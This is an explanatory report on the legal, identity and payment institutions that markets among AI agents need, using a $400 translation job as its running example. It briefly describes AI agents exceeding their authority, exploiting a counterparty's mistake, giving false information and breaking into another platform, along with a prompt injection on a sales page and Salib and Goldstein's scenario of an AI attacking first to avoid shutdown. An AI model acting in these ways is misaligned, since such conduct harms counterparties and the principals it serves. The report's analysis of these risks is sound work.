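# What Institutions Markets Among AI Agents Need to Function Safely

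## What a market among AI agents is, and what can go wrong in it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps toward a goal someone has set for it. Some agents can now make offers, sign agreements and pay. A market among AI agents is any setting where agents buy from and sell to one another. Each agent trades on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal, and the other side of a deal is called the counterparty. A market usually also has an operator, who runs it and can admit, suspend or remove agents.

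Human markets depend on courts, identity records, credit histories, arbitration, and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have met set conditions. People built these institutions for participants who persist, own things and act at human speed, but an AI agent may do none of these. Anyone who wants to open a market to agents has to determine which institutions still work and how to replace those that don't.

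### Three kinds of agent trade

The phrase "agentic commerce" covers three different arrangements. The most familiar is an agent that shops at a store run by people, such as Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse browses and fills in forms by itself but checks with its user before it makes a purchase, and it keeps an audit trail. It can pay through a wallet built by the payments company Stripe, which covers lost or damaged items. Where a shop has no arrangement for agents, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card limited to the purchase the user approved.

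Nearly all existing market institutions still work when an agent shops for a person. The seller is an ordinary business, the buyer is a person who approved the purchase, and the shop can refuse the agent. Shopify opened its merchants' stores to Meta's AI agent, Muse, while Amazon blocked it (Albu 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*).

Things get harder when agents on both sides bargain with each other. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for the same date; one gives way, and the other pays for the concession. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a risk in such bargaining. A principal often does better with a negotiator who is less desperate for agreement than the principal is. Human negotiators with the right stubbornness are hard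 to find, but a firm can, in principle, set an AI agent's preferences largely as it likes. If both sides do so, deals that would have left both better off may fall through. Meta is already working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for dealings between consumers' agents and businesses' agents, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

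Agents can also hire other agents. In another example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent pays a robot to run an errand, and the robot pays a third agent to tell it whether the price is fair. A principal in such a chain may depend on an agent it has never heard of.

### A $400 translation job

Suppose a retailer wants its product pages translated. Its agent hires a translation agent for $400, and the translation agent rents computing power from a third agent for $60. The job can fail at any step.

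1. The retailer tells its agent what it wants, and the agent gets it wrong. Visa (2026) put 22 AI models through 15 shopping tasks in which the customer left some needs unsaid. The models passed 57.2% of runs, and the best passed 82.2%. More than half of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, which works out to nearly a quarter of all runs. Repetition made things look worse: models passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time.

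2. The agent searches for a translator. The listings may be dead or duplicated. The agent's maker may also have a stake in the choice, since Meta, for one, plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

3. The two agents check each other. The translation agent may be last month's cheat under a new name. The retailer's agent may have no authority to spend $400.

4. They bargain. The translation agent's sales page could contain a prompt injection, text placed where the retailer's agent will read it in order to make that agent act against its own principal. The agreed price might then be $4,000.

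5. The translation agent rents computing. It has to find $60 before it has earned anything, so it needs savings, credit or an advance. The computing agent might take the money and deliver nothing. It may also handle the retailer's unpublished text, although the retailer never dealt with it.

6. The translation arrives, and someone has to decide whether it is any good. That person or program is the evaluator. A careless evaluator accepts fluent nonsense; one that favors the retailer rejects good work so that the retailer can keep the $400.

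7. Money changes hands. Whoever moves first takes the risk. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, studied bug reports from agent software projects and found developers dealing with payment failures by withholding the service until settlement, the moment at which payment becomes final. That protects the seller. The retailer has then paid for files that it has not opened.

8. A week later the retailer finds a serious error. A lawsuit would cost far more than $400, and the retailer may not know whom to sue.

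A firm that hires a human freelancer runs most of these risks too. It accepts them because the freelancer has a legal name, a bank account and a reputation to lose, and because both know that a dispute could go to court, even if none ever does.

### What markets take for granted

Hadfield and Koh argue that even simple voluntary trade depends on a body of law. Property law establishes that the seller owns what is being sold. Contract law makes promises binding when delivery comes after the deal, and agency law lets one party make commitments on another's behalf. Private institutions also support trade by keeping records of past conduct or by forming clubs that can expel members. Merchants relied heavily on these institutions before the modern regulatory state existed.

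Market institutions depend on legal identity, which is itself an invention. In ancient Athens a man had to be a registered citizen to own land or to enforce a contract in court. A modern company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and others are willing to sign contracts with it partly because they can sue it. When Hadfield and Koh wrote in September 2025, AI agents had no comparable infrastructure. Registries have since grown quickly, and Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agent identities across 26 blockchains in August 2026. An entry links an agent's address to its capabilities and to feedback on its conduct, but it does not by itself identify anyone a court could summon.

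Muse mostly doesn't need institutions built for agents, because its principal already has a name and a place in the law. One could argue the same for every agent, since each has a principal. Hadfield and Koh answer that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and that instructions are becoming more open-ended, such as "go make $1 million". Chains of agents add to the difficulty, because the retailer may be easy to find while the owner of the computing agent is not. Still, the chapter surveys open questions and doesn't estimate how much trade would fail without new institutions. The case for building them rests on the large differences between agents and human traders.

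An owner can copy an agent in moments and at very little cost, so a thousand copies of one translation agent could bid for the same job or vouch for one another. A new name can cost nearly as little, and if it does, a bad record affects only an agent whose owner chooses to keep its name. An agent also has no assets of its own by default. Hadfield and Koh note that letting people sue agents directly would require agents to hold property that a court could seize.

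Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. Tomašev and colleagues argue that people will therefore often be unable to oversee trading as it happens and must put safeguards in place beforehand. They expect "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with today's automated trading on stock exchanges, which takes place in fractions of a second.

A counterparty also cannot assume that an agent pursues its principal's goals. Developers train agents on examples and rewards that describe the intended goal incompletely. According to Hadfield and Koh, nobody can be sure what the resulting system optimizes.

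The last difference is that many agents may run on the same model, which is easy to overlook when judging agents one at a time. If a thousand buyers misjudge a price independently, and are as likely to guess high as low, most of their errors cancel, and their average guess is off by about 1/32 as much as a typical single guess. If all thousand run on one model and make the same mistake, the errors don't cancel. Their average guess is then off by as much as any one buyer's, and this shared error can move the market price.

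### Planned or accidental, sealed or open

How far such failures spread depends on what the market connects to. Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade, and they classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if someone designed it, or emergent if it arose because many people adopted agents and the agents began to deal with one another. Permeability is how far events inside the economy can affect the ordinary economy, and the reverse. A test market with play money, built by a laboratory, is intentional and almost impermeable. Agents that pay each other in real dollars because their owners happened to connect them form an emergent, permeable economy, which in practice means that they have joined the existing one.

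The authors think that agent markets are heading toward the accidental and permeable kind, because permeability depends on what every firm does. One firm can keep its own agents inside a closed market, but it cannot stop others from connecting theirs to banks and shops. Closing the boundary would require firms to coordinate, and nobody has organized that. A crash among agents could then spread to the wider economy.

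Completely sealing the market would make it useless, because the retailer could not put $400 in or take a translation out. That leaves partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents with supervised exchange into ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing such barriers, but no evidence that any particular one works. The vocabulary does help separate the decision about how to design a market from the decision about how open to make it, since a carefully designed market can still be wide open to the outside.

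### How much agents trade at the end of 2026

Agents still do very little trade compared with ordinary commerce, and the most impressive figures are the least reliable. Many of these figures come from x402, a protocol through which software pays for data, computing and other online services with dollar-pegged digital tokens. Outsiders can count x402 payments because they settle on public blockchains. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on the blockchain Base over 280 days, from September 2025 to June 2026. Visa's network handles that many transactions in a little over four hours.

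An x402 payment carries no label that distinguishes it from similar token transfers. Ling and colleagues therefore counted a transfer only if it left the right kind of record and passed through one of 30 known facilitators, the intermediaries that submit x402 payments to the blockchain. It was harder to find out how many of these payments were real purchases. Investigators of fake trading usually look for robotic timing and identical amounts, but honest agents are also automated and often pay a fixed price per request. So the researchers traced who had funded the paying wallets, grouped linked wallets into clusters, and checked whether the money ever left the cluster.

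| What the payment trail shows | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal: payer and payee belong to one linked cluster | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: the money reaches someone outside the payer's known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

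Only $187,861 of the unattributed money demonstrably reached a service listed in the main x402 catalog. The true size of the independent economy is between that figure and $20.3 million, the total not proved fictitious. The range is wide because the doubtful cases cannot be resolved from blockchain records. Some internal payments may be bookkeeping by a company that holds wallets for real customers, and some unlisted recipients may be genuine private services.

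The catalog is mostly padding, since its 25,163 listings on Base lead to just 811 recipients, only 249 of which ever earned at least $10.

Payment counts are misleading because operators can inflate them at little cost and have a reason to do so. Facilitators cover the blockchain's fees, and public rankings order services by number of transactions. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in roughly two weeks, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. In another cluster, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to one hub, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the 337. This cost the operator $6,917. When the largest facilitator began charging per payment on January 1, 2026, volume began its longest steep fall, although some of the big clusters were winding down in the same weeks.

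Hardly any of this trade resembles the translation job. Ling and colleagues looked for money routed through intermediaries and found almost none. Payments run from a group of wallets to a central hub and mostly stop there. Agents hiring other agents would not produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove fraud, because an honest billing service can produce it too.

A later count suggests that the trade is smaller in dollars. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, in data collected in early August 2026. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of about five cents each. The daily value was roughly a seventh of that in the earlier census, even before any correction for fictitious payments.

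Consumer shopping agents operate on a larger scale. Meta told investors in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse since September 8, according to Osmonbekov. A quarter of them use it daily, shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. If one in 45 Muse users made a single purchase of that size, the total would match the value of all the x402 payments in the census.

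Even so, agents account for little of the card networks' business. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year without disclosing how many came from agents, and that its chief executive called agentic commerce "very small" beside the rest of the business. Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of global e-commerce at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of value. Lack of trust may be part of the reason. In a survey that Visa released in September, 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them.

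Most of the money that agents handle therefore seems to pass through shops run by people, where a buyer, merchant or card company can still step in. Someone designing a market for jobs like the $400 translation has very few real deals to learn from.

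## Decide who is legally responsible for an agent's deals

When the retailer's agent and the translation agent agree on $400, perhaps no person on either side has read the terms. Before opening a market to such deals, a designer has to know whom they bind, if anyone.

### Whether two programs can make a contract

American states dealt with this long before language models existed. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 template for state legislatures, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the resulting terms (Illinois General Assembly, *815 ILCS 333/14*, 2021). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the act. The law firm Proskauer notes that New York is the exception. But the federal E-SIGN Act applies there too, and it upholds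 contracts made through electronic agents as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

The act defines an electronic agent broadly enough that a language model probably qualifies, though the drafters had simpler programs in mind. They thought of an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, and they left courts to adjust that view if programs became able to rewrite their own instructions. Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist, and leaves the terms to ordinary contract law.

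Another part of the act sometimes lets an individual undo a purchase if the seller's program offered no chance to prevent or correct an error. Sellers cannot contract out of this rule, and the Future of Privacy Forum cites it as one reason many shopping agents still ask for confirmation. The rule protects only individuals, so a retail company whose agent hired a translator could not use it.

The nearest thing to a common international rule is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. It too has no force until a legislature enacts it. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality", whose actions always have to be linked to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding who that person is, that procedure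 governs, and a trading platform's rules count if both sides accepted them. Otherwise the action is attributed to whoever used the system to carry it out, even if they didn't expect the outcome. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

So if a translation firm deploys an agent that runs on another company's model, the contracting party is the translation firm, not the company that trained the model. The translation firm buys the $60 of computing under a separate contract with the computing agent's owner. If the computing agent leaks the retailer's unpublished text, the retailer's contract claim is against the translation firm, which may then have to make its own claim against that owner.

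No country appears to have enacted the Model Law yet. UNCITRAL (2025) recorded no enactment in 2024, but the text was only finished that July. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued in September 2026 has no column for the Model Law, though this is weak evidence that no country has enacted it. Slow uptake is normal for these texts. By the end of 2024, only ten states had adopted a 2017 model law on electronic transferable records, compared with 87 for the 1996 model law on electronic commerce. The rules may also spread through other texts. UNCITRAL is incorporating them into a single text on electronic commerce (UNCITRAL, 2026), and the Commonwealth published a model law on digital trade in 2025 that also covers automated contracting.

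### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known case about automated deals that went wrong is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, the trader that keeps a market supplied with offers. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its quoting program, so the program lost access to prices on other exchanges and stopped making offers.

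B2C2, a trading firm, used its own software to place orders on the same exchange. The software calculated each price from orders already on the exchange, so it would have stalled if there were none. To prevent that, a director named Maxime Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On April 19, Quoine's platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. The customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have cost around 12 bitcoin.

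Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. A majority of the court sided with B2C2, finding that the trades were contracts because one program had made an offer and the other had accepted it, even though neither side had known the trades would happen or at what price. Quoine had no right to cancel them because its terms of use called a filled order "irreversible". A separate risk notice warned that Quoine might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but that did not give it the right to do so. An operator that wants the power to undo absurd trades should state it plainly in the rules that members accept.

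Quoine also argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. Under this doctrine, the mistake has to concern a term of the contract, and the other side has to know about it. For example, someone who buys oats in the false belief that they are old has to keep them, even if the seller notices the error. The contract fails only if the seller knows that the buyer thinks the seller is *promising* old oats. Singapore's courts can also intervene when the other side merely should have known about the mistake, but only if it behaved unconscionably.

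Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court looked at what the programmer, Boonen, had known. It asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and intending to exploit the mistake. It found that he had not. It also held that the two customers had not made the kind of mistake the doctrine requires. The programmer's knowledge counts from the time of programming until the contract is made, so a firm cannot discover that its software is exploiting someone's error and leave it running.

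### Whose knowledge counts when the trader is a language model

The court stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. With such software, a judge can trace a strange price back to the instruction that produced it and ask whoever wrote it why it is there, as Boonen could explain the number 10.

Nobody can explain a language model's price in that way. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the retailer, and the person who deployed it may have written only "win translation jobs at a good margin". Suppose the retailer's agent adds a zero by mistake and offers $4,000 for the $400 job. The translation agent notes in its log that this looks like a slip, and accepts. No human at the translation firm knew about the mistake, so the firm can keep the money under the programmer test. The test therefore gives a firm more protection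 when it leaves more decisions to its agent.

The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted two legal scholars, Low and Mik, who had worried that firms trading by algorithm might escape the doctrine of mistake altogether. The court could answer this worry because a programmer's choices reveal a purpose. With a language model, there may be no such choices to examine. A court could instead treat what the agent's log records as the firm's own knowledge, much as courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer. But a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its decision, and a firm could stop keeping logs.

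Courts may do better to ask what a reasonable person would have realized. Jonathan Mance, dissenting in *Quoine*, would have allowed a court to set aside a trade if anyone aware of the circumstances could see that something had gone fundamentally wrong. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues more generally that the law should hold AI to objective standards of conduct because it has no intentions to examine.

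Article 8 of the Model Law is an optional rule of this kind. Under it, a party cannot rely on an automated action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the party knew or should have known that the other side did not expect it. UNCITRAL wrote the rule mainly for AI systems whose outputs are hard to predict, but it also covers interference by third parties.

Under article 8, the retailer could probably avoid paying the $4,000 price, since a translation firm should realize that nobody means to pay ten times the going rate. The same would be true if a prompt injection on the translator's sales page had produced that price. A price of $480 would be much harder to challenge, because it doesn't look like a mistake. Parties can also agree to exclude the article, so an operator that wants the protection should write it into the market's rules and not let members waive it.

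### When an agent gives false information

An agent can also cost its principal money by saying something untrue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, a man had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterward. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that correctly said the discount could not be claimed after travel.

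Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

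The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and a business might get less sympathy than a grieving passenger. But the tribunal's reasoning fits the translation job well. If the translation agent falsely tells the retailer that a qualified human checks every page, the agent's owner will have trouble blaming the software, and an accurate statement elsewhere on the owner's website may not help.

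### Four ways to assign responsibility

These rules mostly concern the person who uses an agent. A legislature, or an operator writing its own rules, could assign responsibility differently. Suppose the translation agent promises twelve languages for $400, although its owner told it to sell only one language per job. The translation firm cannot deliver. The retailer, which has not paid yet, hires a replacement for $2,400 and is $2,000 worse off than under the original deal.

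| Rule | Who bears the $2,000 loss | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|
| The principal always answers | The translation firm | Firms test and restrict their agents, but buyers have little reason to question odd promises |
| The principal answers within the agent's actual or apparent authority | The retailer, if it should have known about the one-language limit; otherwise the translation firm | Firms publish limits and buyers check them |
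| The developer or operator shares liability | The translation firm and anyone else at fault | Developers fix faults that affect many users, but may raise prices or restrict their agents |
| The agent is a legal person | The agent, up to the value of what it owns; the retailer bears the rest | Owners leave little money in their agents unless the law sets a minimum |

Always holding the principal responsible is a simple rule. Hadfield and Koh discuss a version in which every agent must be registered to an identified person or firm that is accountable for all its actions. The obstacle is again foreseeability, because even manufacturers' strict liability has exceptions for unforeseeable behavior by others. One reply is that the translation firm chose to use the agent and keeps the profits. The firm can also test the agent better than the retailer can. But its control is incomplete, since a spending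 limit stops an agent from paying out too much money but not from promising too much work.

If every promise binds the translation firm, the retailer's agent could also profit by looking for sellers that can be talked into absurd deals. An exception like article 8 would remove much of that incentive.

Under the usual rule for human agents, a principal is liable for deals the agent makes within the limits of its authority. That authority can be actual, meaning what the principal has permitted, or apparent, meaning what the principal's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe it has permitted. An agent cannot create apparent authority simply by claiming it, so the translation agent's assurance that it can sell twelve languages would not be enough. If the firm itself advertised twelve languages in a listing, that would probably create apparent authority.

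Software fits awkwardly into this body of law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool that cannot legally be an agent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, Seng and Tan (2021) discuss the argument that programs should have legal personality so that the law can treat them as agents. They thought an Australian ruling that an AI system could be an inventor might signal a shift, but an appeal court overturned it in 2022. Software's legal status matters when an agent exceeds its authority. A human agent who does so can be personally liable to the person misled, but an AI agent has nothing to pay with.

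Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as monitoring and incentives, may work poorly on AI agents, which is another reason to set limits in advance. If each agent carries a mandate, a signed and checkable statement of what it may buy or sell, the retailer's agent can read the one-language limit before it agrees. For trade between firms, this seems the best default because it gives each side a reason to take care where it can easily do so. If the retailer has no practical way to see the limit, the translation firm should bear the loss.

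An operator can adopt such a rule by contract, without waiting for legislation. The rule would bind only those who joined the market, so an outsider whose private data an agent leaked could still sue under ordinary law.

### When the developer should pay

Sharing liability with developers makes most sense when the same fault affects many users. If a popular model regularly ignores limits in its instructions, its developer can fix the fault far more cheaply than thousands of translation firms can guard against it. Developers tend to use their contracts to resist this liability. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers of shopping agents use disclaimers to shift responsibility for transactions to users, although courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that shifts all of it. The Model Law leaves claims against such providers to other law.

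The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume the defect, the causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

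None of this would help the retailer. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, which are the usual result of a bad deal. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. A European firm whose agent makes a bad deal therefore has to rely mainly on its contract with the developer and on national law.

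Whether a developer is liable will often depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. California is now testing how broadly that standard applies. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

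A developer's liability may depend largely on how precisely it has to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone could have predicted the exact steps the agents took, but it was much easier to predict that agents with weak safeguards might break into other systems. The judges in *Quoine* faced a similar choice and asked only whether the programmer had contemplated a type of mistake, since programmers "are not expected to be prophets". If courts take the same approach to harm by AI, developers will struggle to argue that a familiar kind of failure was unforeseeable.

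The suit is a limited guide to market disputes, though, because it concerns a break-in rather than a bad deal. OpenAI was also running the agents itself, so the court need not divide responsibility between a developer and a customer.

### Whether the agent itself should answer

Hadfield and Koh compare legal personhood for agents with the invention of the corporation, another artificial entity that takes part in the economy. A court could seize only what such an agent owned, so if the translation agent had $150, the retailer could recover only $150 of its $2,000 loss.

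The most ambitious case for giving AI such rights, made in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), concerns powerful future systems whose goals conflict with ours. Under present law, people can switch off or alter such a system whenever they like, and it can own nothing, so it has little to lose by attacking first. People know this, so they have reason to act first as well, although both sides would do better in peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving these systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries. Each side could then expect to gain from years of trade, which a conflict would put at risk.

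This argument applies only to an AI that has lasting goals of its own and can keep what it earns. A translation agent that runs for an afternoon and hands its income to its owner meets neither condition, so giving it a right to own property would change little about how it behaves.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) wrote *Of, for, and by the people* in response to a European Parliament proposal to consider "electronic personality" for robots. They accept that a legal system could make robots legal persons, as it has already done with companies, but they object that people would use this to avoid liability. An owner could have a robot or program sign the risky contracts and keep the profits elsewhere, so anyone harmed would have a claim only against a robot or program with no assets. This would be even easier with AI agents, because the owner could abandon an agent that lost in court and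 start a copy.

Rules on minimum assets would address part of this objection. But a translation firm can already get most of the same effect by setting up a limited company with some capital and having the agent act for that company. Courts have long experience with people who hide behind companies, and can sometimes make the owners pay. For small commercial jobs, legal personhood for the agent seems to add too little to justify giving up this experience.

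### Making sure that someone can pay

Whichever rule a market adopts, the responsible party may have no money to pay damages. Compulsory insurance addresses this problem for drivers, whose victims do not choose who hits them. The retailer chooses its translator, so it could refuse to deal with an uninsured one. But it does not choose the computing agent that handles its text further down the chain, so the argument for compulsory insurance is stronger there. A market operator could require proof of insurance for entry.

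Insurance can also encourage owners to be careful if insurers charge less for agents with tight limits and good records. But owners may take less care when someone else will cover their losses, so policies usually make the policyholder pay the first part of each loss.

Agents that share a model are difficult to insure because they can all fail at once. Imagine 1,000 translation agents, each with a 1-in-200 chance per year of causing a $2,000 claim. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about five claims a year, or $10,000, and can cover them by charging each owner $10 a year plus expenses. If all 1,000 run on one model and fail together once in 200 years, the average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer owes $2 million at once, which equals 200 years of the $10 charges from all 1,000 owners.

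Some insurers are already wary of covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An operator that requires insurance should therefore check that the policy covers what agents do. It should also ask how much the insurer could pay if many agents failed on the same day.

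## Check who an agent is and what it may do

Holding the translation firm responsible for its agent does little to help a retailer that cannot find out which firm it is dealing with. Each side also needs to know what the other's agent is allowed to do.

### Four things an identity can name

Suppose the translation firm rents its agent from a software company, which built the agent on an AI laboratory's model. A hundred copies of the agent are running at once. An identity could refer to the copy, the model, the software company or the translation firm, and later safeguards differ in which of these they depend on.

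| What the identity names | In the translation job | Safeguards that need it |
|---|---|---|
| The running instance | The copy that agreed to the $400 price | Tracing a disputed deal; stopping one faulty agent |
| The underlying model | The laboratory's model, in its exact version | Tests of conduct; noticing that many traders could fail together |
| The company that runs the software | The software company | Repairing or stopping every copy at once |
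| The accountable principal | The translation firm | Lawsuits, insurance, lasting records of conduct |

If a market records only instances, the translation firm can delete a badly behaved copy and start another. If it records only firms and a prompt injection takes over one copy, the operator has to suspend all hundred or none. The model is the hardest of the four to verify. A signature proves that the sender holds a certain key, but not which model produced the message, so the firm could advertise an expensive model and run a cheap one.

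*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an ID that leads to information about the system, such as its safety certifications and whom to contact to shut it down. The paper compares this to aviation, where identifying one Boeing 747 also gives access to what is known about other 747s. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes IDs from identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person, and from certification, which offers some assurance about how the agent behaves. It classes all three as agent infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside the agents that shape how agents interact with the world.

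In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether it should depend on hardware, software or an organization. A market probably needs a lasting identity for the firm and a short-lived one for each agent instance.

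### From credential to purchase

Most current designs use pairs of cryptographic keys. An agent signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For the $400 job, admission could work like this:

1. An issuer that the market trusts checks each firm's company registration. It then signs a credential that links the firm to its agent's public key.

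2. The retailer signs a mandate for its agent. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the private key.

3. The retailer's agent signs its offer, together with the time and a random number. Nobody can then alter the offer or send it a second time unnoticed.

4. The translation firm's software checks the signature on the offer and the retailer's signature on the mandate. The retailer's side checks the translation firm's credential in the same way.

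5. The software compares the deal with the mandate. The work must be of the right kind, the price at most $400, and the mandate still in force.

6. If the retailer cancels the mandate, or the issuer withdraws a credential, later checks must fail.

Ordinary code should check an agent's identity and permissions, because a clever message might persuade a language model to skip the check. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of AP2, an open payment protocol that Google created, requires this. The code must treat any condition it doesn't recognize as failed.

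The fifth step can fail when an agent reuses a mandate. Suppose the retailer's agent shows the same $400 mandate to three translators. Each sees a valid signature and an acceptable price, so all three accept and the retailer owes $1,200. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse such a mandate until the first seller has rejected it. Payment companies may also refuse overlapping purchases, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, but they don't have to. A market operator can see all three deals, so it should keep a running total and block the second and third.

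A running total also helps when revocation is slow. If sellers update their lists of canceled mandates every ten minutes, an agent that buys something every second can make 600 purchases after its owner cancels its mandate. A $400 ceiling on the total limits the loss to $400 however long the update takes.

AP2 relies heavily on short lifetimes and recommends that a mandate last only as long as the task needs. In its example, a mandate to buy gold sneakers expires after an hour and has a $200 limit. A translation job takes longer than a sneaker purchase, so its mandate needs a longer life and a faster way to cancel. *AAP* (2026), an individual's proposal for an internet standard, would have issuers pass revocations on to one another within a fixed time.

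### Passing authority to the $60 subcontractor

If the translation firm pays for computing with its own money, the firm must give its agent a separate mandate, and the retailer only has to decide who may see its text. If the retailer instead lets the translation agent draw $60 of the price in advance, both spending power and access to the text pass down the chain. Each agent should receive only what its part of the job requires.

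| Term | Retailer's agent | Translation agent | Computing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Buy a French translation of 50 product pages | Translate those 50 pages | Run the translation software on them |
| Ceiling | $400 in total | $60 of the $400, for computing only | $0 |
| Expiry | Friday, 6 p.m. | Friday, noon | Thursday, 6 p.m. |
| Access to the text | May send it to one translator | May send it to one computing provider | May process it, then must delete it |
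| Right to subcontract | Translation, with computing below it | Computing only | None |

Baur Software, a small open-source project, builds a version of this into its software by requiring each mandate to be at least as restrictive as the one above it. That rule doesn't limit total spending, because an agent with a $400 mandate could hand out ten mandates of $60 each, which together allow $600 of spending. The software also has to subtract the amount of each mandate an agent hands out from what the agent has left.

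Each mandate should also refer to its parent, so that the computing agent's access ends if the retailer cancels the job. But no technical rule can make the computing agent forget text it has already read. The deletion term is a promise that the retailer would need some way to enforce.

AP2's current specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. Its designers think the protocol could support it, but for now an operator that wants what the middle column of this table describes has to write its own rules. *AAP* includes a format for such delegation, though it is still a draft.

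### What the payment schemes check

AP2 mainly addresses what an agent may buy, while Visa's scheme mainly addresses whether a merchant should let the agent in. AP2 is meant to work even when the agent is untrustworthy.

Under AP2, a person can approve the final details of a purchase or sign an "open" mandate in advance, listing allowed sellers, items and amounts. When the agent finds a match, it signs a "closed" mandate for that deal and presents both mandates. One such pair covers the goods and goes to the seller, while another covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. If the seller cannot tell whether a deal meets the conditions, it can send the agent back to get the user's approval.

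Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants recognize agents that Visa has approved. Websites have usually recognized automated visitors by their network address and the name their software gives, and Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* notes that both are easy to fake. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a Visa-approved agent signs its requests, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. The merchant also checks the agent against Visa's registry. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent indicates whether it wants to browse or buy and whether its user already has an account with the shop, and it can include payment details.

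Mastercard combines the two approaches. In Agent Pay, only verified agents can start a transaction, and tokens protect the card details, according to Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, an open specification for a signed chain of authority from the card's issuer to the user to the agent. When the user is absent, the merchant gets enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation (The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*).

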